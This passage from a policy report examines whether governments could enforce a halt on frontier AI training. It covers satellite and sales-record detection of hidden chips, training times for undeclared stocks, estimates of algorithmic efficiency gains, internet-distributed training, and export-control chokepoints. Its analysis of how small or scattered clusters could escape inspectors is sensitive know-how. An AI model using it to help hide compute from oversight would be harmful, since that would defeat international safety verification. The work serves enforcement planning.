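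Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. Their main evidence is a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test set and missed all four smaller ones, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts.

Electricity records could also help investigators find AI chips, which draw power steadily day and night. But cold stores, some factories and cryptocurrency mines do too, and investigators would have to rule these out one by one. American officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. Investigators would also need help from the electricity companies, whereas a satellite can photograph a site without anybody's permission. Deliberate concealment weakens all these methods, and Koopmanschap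 and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

The figure of 10,000 is a rough guide. As the paper acknowledges, it depends on a single open analysis, which shows that sites of that size can be detected but not that smaller ones can't. Four missed data centres are a very small sample. The figure also really describes 10 megawatts of heat, and newer chips do more computing per megawatt. Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment, by Epoch AI's figures, so a 10-megawatt site at that rate would hold more than 12,000. The paper also leaves out gaming chips and ordinary processors.

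Researchers using public information have become much better at finding large sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025) estimated that its list covered 10–20% of existing capacity.

By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI says its researchers start from company announcements, news reports, social media and satellite images, then check the details against building permits and company documents. But nobody is trying to hide most of these sites, and they average about 160 megawatts, so finding them is weak evidence that researchers could find sites a tenth of that size or smaller.

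### What governments could do that researchers cannot

MIRI's draft agreement requires governments to locate existing chips because they can enforce a training limit only on chips they know about. The United States and China would not trust each other, so each would want proof that the other had no secret project. The draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities makes the search harder. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so governments would have to look for clusters that a small company could afford.

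Scher and colleagues think the search is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier training needs thousands of them. They expect intelligence agencies and police to combine supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, inspections and whistleblower tips, rather than rely on satellite images alone. This is a good answer to the 10,000 figure, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept part of it, noting that intelligence agencies may have abilities not described in published research.

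Governments could most easily find chips held by private owners in countries that take part in a halt. A government can order Nvidia and its distributors to hand over their sales records, require buyers to account for every chip, and punish those who lie. Researchers have to infer the same information from quarterly revenue. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Researchers can point out that this gap looks like smuggling, but customs officers in the two countries could look up the shipments and the names of the buyers.

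Sales records have gaps too. The roughly 50,000 chips missing in the Megaspeed case could fill five clusters at the 10,000-chip limit. Nobody searched for those chips as hard as governments would during a halt, but the case suggests that a search of sales records would miss some chips.

The case that existing chips could be found is weakest when a government hides its own. Its police and electricity companies would not help foreign inspectors, who would have to depend on satellites, spies and informers. How small a site the inspectors could find is not publicly known. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home, and what the two countries would do after finding a violation.

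### If 2% of the stock stayed hidden

If chip production stopped at the end of 2026 and owners declared 98% of the stock, the undeclared 2% would come to 1.1 million H100-equivalents, not counting chips still in production. Assuming that 2% would go undeclared is not extreme, since Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling to China equals about 3% of the stock at the end of 2025.

The table shows how long a training run would take if the missing chips were all at one site or split evenly among separate sites. The times come from the training-time formula with 40% utilization, and each is for one site working alone.

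| H100-equivalents per site | Number of sites | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100,000 | 1 | 38 minutes | 6 hours | 26 days |
| 100,000 | 11 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 110 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 11,000 | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |

If the missing chips were all in one place, they could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in less than a month. But the site would be three-quarters the size of Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI lists as the largest AI data centre in the world, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents. If it were as energy-efficient as Colossus 2, it would need more than 900 megawatts. It is hard to believe anyone could keep such a site secret.

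The more realistic danger is a single site of about 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could finish the same run in 290 days with only 0.18% of the stock. To rule out such a site through records alone, governments would have to account for more than 99.8% of all AI chips, and no existing tracking system comes close to that. They would therefore also need satellites and informers to find the site before the run ended.

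If thousands of unconnected owners each kept a hundred chips, none could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP alone before the chips wore out. They would have to sell their chips to one buyer or train a model together over long distances, which developers have so far managed only at a small fraction of frontier scale. Who holds the missing chips may therefore matter more than how many there are. A government could gather its chips in one place, while private owners would first have to find one another and risk being reported.

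Hidden chips become a bigger problem the longer a halt is delayed. If 2% of the stock had stayed hidden at the end of 2025, that would have been 400,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 72 days. If the stock grows 2.6-fold again in 2027, 2% of it will be almost 2.9 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year, enough to finish the same run in ten days.

Whether governments could find enough of the chips also depends on the training limit they choose. Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* would both set it at 10^27 FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need eight years to reach that limit, so satellites could find nearly every site that mattered. But 10^27 FLOP is about twice what Grok 4 took, so developers could still train models beyond today's, and the agreement would not be a halt as defined here. MIRI would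 set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, which the same site could reach in three days. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents, with cooling equipment like a hotel's, could reach it in a month. Enforcing that limit would depend mainly on sales records, inspections and whistleblowers.

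## How fast the computing needed for a dangerous model is falling

A hidden site with 1,000 chips could become dangerous without adding chips, because algorithms keep getting more efficient. How soon that could happen depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Published estimates of that rate range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year.

### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

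Researchers have to estimate algorithmic efficiency indirectly. They collect data on models of different ages and sizes, fit an equation that relates performance to training compute and release date, and use it to calculate how much less compute a model would need to reach the same score a year later.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. Their measure of performance was how well each model predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They started from a known relationship between a model's prediction error, its number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens it trains on (D):

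> error = A / N^α + B / D^β

The researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to the data. To account for the date, they let each parameter and token count for more as the years pass. Because training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, the two rates of improvement together determine how fast the compute requirement falls. The requirement halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), a 2.8-fold reduction each year, which most people round to threefold.

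This method assumes that every developer's algorithms were equally good at any date, which is clearly false. Anson Ho, who led the study, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that correcting for this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. The study also covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

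*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses test results instead, combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. To isolate the effect of compute, it compares Meta's Llama models within each generation, since these share a training method. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raised capability by 0.168 points. Among frontier models, better methods raised capability by 0.297 points a year at constant compute. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. But the three Llama generations give very different values for the effect of compute, and the resulting estimates range from no yearly improvement to 50-fold.

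*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls about 3.5-fold a year. It measures capability by the length of the tasks that models can complete, which includes the effect of post-training. However, it relies on only two model families to estimate the effect of extra compute.

### Why the estimates differ

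Part of the disagreement is about whether better algorithms help everyone equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations saved the same proportion of compute at every size tested, and together these reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Two other changes saved a larger proportion as training runs grew. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

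The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about eightfold to 29-fold as compute increased in the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that it was 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. They estimate that all the innovations together made training 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year, and that the two changes whose benefit depends on scale account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Training at 10^16 FLOP would have become only about 20 times as efficient over the same period, a smaller gain than the improvement in hardware.

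Those totals are uncertain, because the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP and the conclusions are about runs roughly 100,000 times larger. Still, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) also found slow progress at small scale. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, they trained models with the typical methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. The compute requirement fell only 1.57-fold a year. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold over the six years, and better model design cut it 3.7-fold. They expect their figure to be too low for frontier models, because many innovations make large runs workable but do little for small ones.

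The highest estimates are for catching up, meaning how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) tracked the least compute used to reach each score on a widely used index between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Results for individual score levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, and a commenter objected that a method with such erratic results is unreliable. Scher, who also worked on MIRI's draft agreement, puts little weight on the exact numbers and expects about 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. The commenter still forecast a fall of about 13-fold in the compute needed for one particular score in the year to September 2026, so both thought threefold was too low for catching up.

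Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI survey is that training, counting all its stages, becomes ten times more efficient each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better data. At tenfold a year, training would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain that.

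Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained more from better algorithms than small ones. This offers limited reassurance for a halt, because "small" refers to the size of the training run, and a few chips can complete a large run given enough time. Sixteen H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in two to five years. That is about 77 times the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues calculate their 3,360-fold gain, so a patient hidden project could use nearly everything researchers have discovered so far. It would lack the large runs needed to discover the next such improvement.

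The rate at which developers catch up mainly shows how quickly the computing needed to reproduce today's models will fall. During a halt, nobody would be further ahead to learn from, so a hidden project trying to go beyond today's models would probably progress more slowly than Scher's figures suggest.

### From 100,000 chips to 16

If the training time stays the same, the number of chips a capability requires falls at the same rate as the compute:

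> years = log(chips needed now / chips available) / log(yearly gain)

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 100,000 chips today. The table shows how long it would take for 10,000 chips to be enough, then 1,000, then 16. A site with 10,000 chips is about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, and 16 chips is the most that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored facilities.

| Yearly gain | Basis | Years to 10,000 chips | Years to 1,000 | Years to 16 |
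|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han, small runs | 5.1 | 10.2 | 19.4 |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.1 | 6.2 | 11.8 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| 6-fold | Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 20-fold | Scher's expectation for catching up | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.9 |

At the historical rate, inspectors could no longer rely on satellites alone after about two years, and after about eight years they would have to look for clusters as small as two servers. At Epoch AI's rate, these changes would come after one year and a little under four years.

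A hidden project could also train for longer. If a training run needs 100,000 chips for three months, 12,500 chips could do the same work in two years without better algorithms. A threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency would reduce the requirement to 10,000 chips for less than three months.

Continued chip production would shorten these times further. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, this would cut the cost of reaching a given capability almost fourfold a year. A moratorium on new chips would remove the hardware part of that decline.

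The starting figure of 100,000 chips is only an illustration. Scher and colleagues write that they chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. Capabilities are hard to predict before training, and even the compute used for today's best models is unclear because leading developers often don't disclose it. Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3 took only a twentieth as much compute as Grok 4.

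If the true number is 10,000 chips instead of 100,000, every date the table gives for a threefold rate comes 2.1 years sooner, and if it is a million, 2.1 years later. At a tenfold rate, the same error shifts the dates by only one year, so when progress is fast, the rate matters more than the starting point.

### Training over the internet

The table assumes a project has all its chips in one place, as frontier training normally requires. If developers could use scattered chips, inspectors would have to find many small sites.

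*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who could join and leave freely. Each participant had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps, then sent the others only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, with each value rounded to two bits. This made the messages more than 146 times smaller. In March 2026 Lidin and colleagues described the run as the largest of its kind. The run used 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out to about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about half of MIRI's limit and 0.1% of the compute used to train Grok 4. The model performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023.

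Eight B200s equal about 20 H100s, so MIRI's draft would already require each of these participants to move its chips into a monitored facility. Consumer hardware would be harder to control. *Agora* (2026) describes a run in which 330 contributors, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, using about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. At the same pace, the group would need more than four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Reaching it in 40 days would take about 13,000 contributors.

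Projects like these depend on recruiting strangers in public, so a government could find them easily. Covenant-72B also had fewer participants than planned for part of the run and had to extend its schedule. A government that wanted to cheat would be better placed, since it could link ten hidden sites of 1,000 chips each without recruiting anybody. Covenant-72B suggests that such sites could train a model together over ordinary internet connections, though nobody has shown that this works near frontier scale.

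A small conventional cluster may be the greater concern. In August 2026 Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford and has ten full-time staff, started training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion for each token. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the run was to take about three months on 11 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks and use 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is nearly three times MIRI's limit, yet the 792 chips equal only about 2,000 H100s, far too few for satellites to detect reliably. In early September the run was going "almost boringly well", according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026).

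Marin also provides a recent example of better algorithms at a realistic scale. In an earlier run of 10^23 FLOP, the team switched to a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each token. Hall reports that the new recipe was 6.7 times as efficient in theory as the team's previous one and 3.6 times as fast on its hardware.

### Copying a stronger model

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, but a project that can use somebody else's model doesn't need to repeat that training.

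Distillation helps to explain why catching up is so much faster than leading. A small model trained on a stronger model's outputs can approach the stronger model's abilities but generally can't go far beyond them, so distilling today's models does not produce a dangerous one if none of them is already dangerous. But if developers train a dangerous model before the halt begins, hidden projects that can get its outputs could reproduce much of it with far less compute. Governments would then have to restrict who can use the original model, which a limit on training runs doesn't do.

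### Post-training and inference

Developers can also improve a model through post-training, without repeating its pre-training. An increasingly important part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. For 18 months, all the gains in its flagship models came from post-training.

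Epoch AI's survey cites an estimate that switching to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved results on some science and mathematics tests by as much as using about ten times more pre-training compute would have. Other individual post-training techniques have usually been equivalent to increasing pre-training compute by between five and 30 times. The estimates based on pre-training leave out these gains, which is partly why Ho's current best guess is so much higher than the 2024 figure.

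Post-training suits a hidden project because the project can start from a strong model that anyone can download. MIRI's draft limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP, but 16 H100s could perform that much computation in about six months. It is unknown how far post-training can improve a fixed base model. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites evidence that reinforcement learning works badly on small models and levels off earlier on them than on larger ones, so a project that could get only a weak base model would gain less.

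A model given more compute at inference can think for longer and solve harder problems, and no limit on training compute restricts that. But its owner has to spend that compute again on every task. If a dangerous capability needs thousands of chips to run, a hidden project with 16 chips would struggle to use it even after training the model. Scher and colleagues regard inference mainly as a threat to their plan, because a discovery that made much better use of it could arrive with little warning.

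### Whether AI will speed up the research

Better algorithms come mostly from ordinary research and engineering, and Scher and Thiergart warn that AI may automate this work relatively early. If that happens, the yearly gains in the table could grow even during a halt, because existing models would still be running.

Ho, Denain and colleagues searched past benchmark results for faster progress and found one sign of it: the rate of improvement at the frontier almost doubled from about April 2024. But reasoning models, which appeared a few months later, are the more likely explanation. The same test also gave a false positive in 38% of simulations with no acceleration.

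Forecasts depend heavily on how much progress each additional unit of research effort produces. If doubling all the research done so far more than doubles algorithmic efficiency, AI systems that do research could improve themselves faster and faster without new chips. If it less than doubles efficiency, the process slows down. Published estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. Ho points out that many of them assume threefold yearly progress, so a tenfold rate would make an acceleration look much more likely. However, some of the gains they attribute to research effort may have come from larger training runs.

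Ho expects automation to speed up progress but puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in one year at only about 15%. With an improvement of that size, a capability that needs 100,000 chips would need only one, and no inspection system could cope with that.

Data could be another constraint, since automated researchers would still need examples and practice tasks to train their successors. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that this would slow an acceleration but not stop it. Patel and Han relay Ryan Greenblatt's related observation that many past improvements in training data are ones an automated researcher could find just by running tests.

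### Whether a halt on hardware would slow algorithms too

Frontier developers have kept using more chips even as algorithms have improved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year. Together with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, this gives developers about 15 times as much effective compute each year. Companies would be unlikely to buy so much hardware if better algorithms could replace it. But this doesn't show that matching older capabilities will continue to require as much compute, and a halt has to prevent anyone from reaching a dangerous level, even one far below what an unrestricted company could have built.

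A stronger reason to think that a halt on hardware would also slow algorithmic progress is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, and some ideas show their value only in large runs. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. The reverse also happens. If the transformer's advantage was only eightfold in small experiments, a team without large clusters could easily have underrated it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, might substantially slow algorithmic progress.

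Forethought tries to estimate this effect with figures from an earlier version of their paper. With compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every seven months. If everyone had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that improvement would have come from the transformer. At that slower rate, about 1.9-fold a year, the number of chips needed would take almost 14 years to fall from 100,000 to 16, instead of eight.

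But some progress does not depend on large runs. Patel and Han found their 12-fold compute saving from better data in runs of at most 10^19 FLOP, each of which 16 H100s could complete in under half an hour. MIRI's draft lets anyone train up to 10^22 FLOP without approval, enough for a thousand such experiments. Forethought cites work suggesting that filtering data helps less as runs grow, so some of these savings may not carry over to larger models. Post-training has produced much of the recent progress, but nobody has measured how much it depends on scale. So a halt would probably slow algorithmic progress, perhaps by half, but would not stop it.

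The kind of halt would also affect how much the fall in required computing slowed. Dismantling the chips would remove most of the means of experimenting. A moratorium on new chips would leave tens of millions of H100-equivalents in use, more than researchers have ever had for experiments. A strict limit on training runs would at least prevent the large tests.

### MIRI's case for limiting research

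Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they think a halt would fail without it. They argue that if the threefold yearly trend continued, inspectors enforcing the same limit on capabilities would have to look for clusters a third the size of the year before's, and eventually monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable in any case.

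The same trend would undermine the limit on permitted training. A run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP uses one five-hundredth of the computing that went into training Grok 4. A developer who stayed within the limit could match Grok 4 after about 5.7 years with a threefold yearly gain, or 2.7 years with a tenfold gain. The council in MIRI's draft could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would ban more models that are harmless.

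Sudden advances worry them more than the average rate of progress. They cite Ho and colleagues' estimate that the transformer alone reduced compute requirements 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. Steady improvement would give governments time to notice that the agreement was becoming unsafe, but a single discovery of that size might not. Somebody could also develop a form of AI outside deep learning that needs far less computing power, and limits on chips would then offer no protection.

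Their proposed ban covers research that advances general AI capabilities or makes the agreement harder to verify. Work on specific applications such as self-driving cars could continue. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research, and they compare the ban with existing restrictions on nuclear research. Monitoring training runs would also help enforce the ban, because an unfamiliar method in a run would be evidence that somebody had broken it.

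Forethought replies that if most gains depend on scale, the threefold trend overstates what researchers could achieve under a cap on training runs. The cap would then work better than MIRI expects, and the ban would be less necessary. The same reasoning counts against plans that let training runs grow while trying to hold algorithms back. The AI Futures Project's plan would raise the largest runs from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035, and Forethought expects larger runs to make new scale-dependent improvements easier to notice and harder to suppress.

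Forethought's reply weakens the argument from the trend but leaves the argument from sudden advances mostly intact, because the extent to which past advances depended on scale is weak evidence of what a new approach would require. Even if the computing needed fell at half its historical rate, a limit that inspectors could enforce at first would become harder to enforce every year. A halt of two or three years might work without research limits if it began with a low cap and most chips under supervision. A halt meant to last for decades, like MIRI's, could not. But a ban on research would be harder to verify than any limit on hardware, because satellites can spot a chip factory but not a few researchers testing an idea on 16 chips.

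## Whether the governments that hold the chokepoints would use them

Governments would have to impose any limit on chips or research. Six governments have authority over the main suppliers of AI chips, and China controls minerals that those six need. Several of the six have blocked sales of chipmaking machines, chips or memory to China at various times since 2019. That record shows how well the chokepoints work and what governments have wanted to achieve with them.

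### Who could act, and under what law

The table lists each government's existing powers and the most it could do without help from the others.

| Government | Main suppliers | Existing legal power | What it could stop alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia and other designers, Micron, Intel, toolmakers | Export licences, including for some goods made abroad | Designs, tools and repairs for most leading-edge factories |
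| Taiwan | TSMC | Export licences; approval of TSMC's foreign projects | Most new AI chips, within months |
| South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung | Export licences | About four-fifths of HBM |
| Netherlands | ASML | Export licences for EUV and some DUV machines | New leading-edge factories |
| Germany | Zeiss | Export licences, which mostly don't apply inside the EU | New EUV machines, probably only with a new law |
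| Japan | Tokyo Electron, Screen, Nikon | Export licences, tightened for chip tools in 2023 | Most new leading-edge factories |
| China | Refiners of rare earths and other minerals | Export licences | Minerals for magnets, weapons and some chips |

Nearly all of these powers apply only to exports. In Taiwan and South Korea, refusing export licences would have much the same effect as closing the plants, because TSMC and the memory makers sell mainly to foreign customers. But an American export ban would not stop Nvidia from selling chips to a data centre in Texas, so the US government would probably need a new law to stop production or training at home.

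The United States claims the broadest authority, since its export controls also cover some foreign-made goods. One rule covers products in which American components exceed a set share of the value. Another, the Foreign Direct Product Rule, covers products made with American technology or software. Leading-edge chip factories everywhere use American tools, so the US government could in principle restrict what TSMC sells and to whom.

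### Retaliation and the need for a coalition

If the Netherlands stopped exporting EUV machines to everyone, ASML would lose most of its business with Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, while factories that already have the machines would keep making AI chips. Taiwan could disrupt the supply of AI chips much more, but it relies on American support against China and would be cutting off America's largest companies. A small country that acted alone would suffer most of the harm and could not be sure of bringing about a halt.

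China can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals. It refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven of these metals, including two used in magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. In October 2025, Beijing added five more and extended the controls to foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips.

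Beijing paused the October measures for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026, it extended the pause only until 10 January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Beijing has also suspended a separate ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. That suspension lasts until 27 January 2027, although American military users still cannot buy the metals, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The short extensions let Beijing renew the threat every few weeks.

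China's minerals are more useful for punishing other countries than for stopping AI. *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, mentions raw materials but places the critical links in chip design, equipment and manufacturing. If China retaliated against a halt by restricting minerals, carmakers and arms manufacturers would probably suffer first. A government trying to impose a halt on China would therefore have to defend it to industries unrelated to AI.

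A coalition would spread these costs and keep rivals from taking the customers of any supplier that stopped. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea could stop nearly all production of AI chips outside China. With the Netherlands and Japan, they could also keep replacement factories from opening elsewhere. But only Beijing can close the Chinese chipmakers SMIC and CXMT, so a halt that includes China needs Beijing's consent or a much harsher embargo than anyone has tried.

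### What the controls have achieved since 2019

The refusal to sell China EUV machines is the clearest case of a chokepoint working. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship one to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020) describes how Washington got the sale stopped. American officials first looked for a way to block it themselves. At the time, they could require a licence only if American components made up more than 25% of the machine's value, and an audit reportedly found that they did not.

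So US officials tried to persuade the Dutch. They held at least four rounds of talks, the secretary of state lobbied the prime minister, and in July 2019 the White House showed him a classified intelligence report. The licence had expired on 30 June, the Dutch did not renew it, and the $150 million machine never shipped.

ASML has still not sold China an EUV machine (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*), so SMIC has had to use DUV machines. Refusing one licence for seven years has held back China's chip industry, though Chinese companies have still made 7-nanometre chips, which are good enough to train large models. The refusal cost ASML little, because the company expected its Chinese sales to grow anyway as it shipped older machines. By 2025 China accounted for nearly a third of ASML's revenue.

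In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, and tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment. The chip ban achieved little in its first year because Nvidia designed chips that complied. The equipment controls needed allies' cooperation, and the Netherlands and Japan adopted their own in 2023. McGuire credits the combined restrictions with keeping SMIC at 7 nanometres, though Clingendael mentions claims that SMIC has already made 5-nanometre circuits.

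The allies' rules never fully matched the American ones. In a statement accompanying Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, McGuire says Chinese firms used the differences, along with front companies, to buy "hundreds of billions of dollars worth of advanced tools". Any halt that left such gaps would have the same problem. A factory needs to buy its machines only once, so if one country imposes its ban a year late, the factory may already have them.

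In December 2024, the United States also restricted China's access to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Huawei could not replace. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but would have enough memory to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips. At two dies per chip, that many dies would have been enough for 750,000. The controls also applied to Samsung, a South Korean company, so the United States can restrict some foreign suppliers without a new treaty. But Chinese stockpiling delayed the full impact of the controls until about 2026.

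The three cases show that governments can keep a determined buyer short of machines and memory for years. In each case, though, the aim was to stay ahead of China. McGuire says the 2022 restrictions were meant to maximise America's AI advantage, and supporters of the latest bill also talk about winning the AI race. Denying a rival the means to build AI is much easier to defend at home than giving up those means oneself, and no government has yet used a chokepoint to do so.

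### How far allies will go

The latest bill, the MATCH Act, would apply much more pressure. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China and cut off five Chinese chipmakers from repairs and technical support. Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar rules. If they made no progress, the US Commerce Department would apply American rules to their companies through the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment removed a blanket ban on one kind of etching machine but kept the main proposals.

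In January 2025 the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, said that his country and the United States "are aligned" on China (Bloomberg, *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says*, 2025). The MATCH Act has since strained that alignment. The Dutch foreign ministry called American rules that reach into other countries "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November 2026 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). He feared that ASML might be unable to do any business in China.

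*ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) estimates that the act could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales. The Dutch government is resisting it, even though the request comes from the United States, its main ally, and ASML's customers outside China would be unaffected. A halt would also require ASML to stop selling EUV machines to TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

Repairs are especially important in the dispute because China's existing DUV machines depend on them. The Netherlands has not yet fully used its power to withhold repairs, and its reaction suggests that it would need a much stronger reason to do so than American competition with China.

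### Whether using a chokepoint wears it out

Critics argue that export controls are self-defeating. Chinese chipmakers have little reason to put up with unreliable domestic machines while they can buy from ASML. If controls block those purchases, they have to buy the domestic machines, which gives Chinese toolmakers the money and factory experience they need to improve. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that limits on sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. Some Europeans favor loosening the controls for this reason, so that ASML can take business from state-backed competitors.

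Dassen has an interest in selling more machines, but the mechanism is plausible, because Chinese chipmakers that long avoided domestic machines are now due to try them.

McGuire's figures are the main evidence against the claim that export controls are making China catch up quickly. In late 2025 the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the companies' published plans implied that the gap would grow to seventeenfold by the second half of 2027. Huawei's main chips for 2026 were due to be less powerful on paper than the one it was already selling.

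China also began this effort before most of the controls existed. Alper and colleagues reported in January 2020 that Beijing had made catching up in chipmaking a national priority and was spending tens of billions of dollars on it. So selling China more machines probably would not have persuaded it to stop developing its own.

Neither side can observe what would have happened without controls, and the two sides measure different things. McGuire compares China with the United States, whose suppliers are also improving. A halt depends more on the date when China can train a dangerous model without foreign help. Controls could widen China's gap with Nvidia and still bring that date forward, if they led China to build a small but complete domestic supply chain sooner. The evidence so far suggests that controls have set China back more than they have helped it, but each control gives China another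 reason to replace the restricted part.

A chokepoint would weaken over time even if governments never used it, because Beijing wants to be self-sufficient either way. For people who want a halt, the worst case may be controls tight enough to alarm China but too weak to stop it.

### The governments and companies would be stopping themselves

The hardest objection is that the governments able to force a halt may not want one. The United States has the most power over the supply chain and is also ahead in the AI race. Its leading companies, and TSMC in Taiwan, earn enormous sums from the activity a halt would end.

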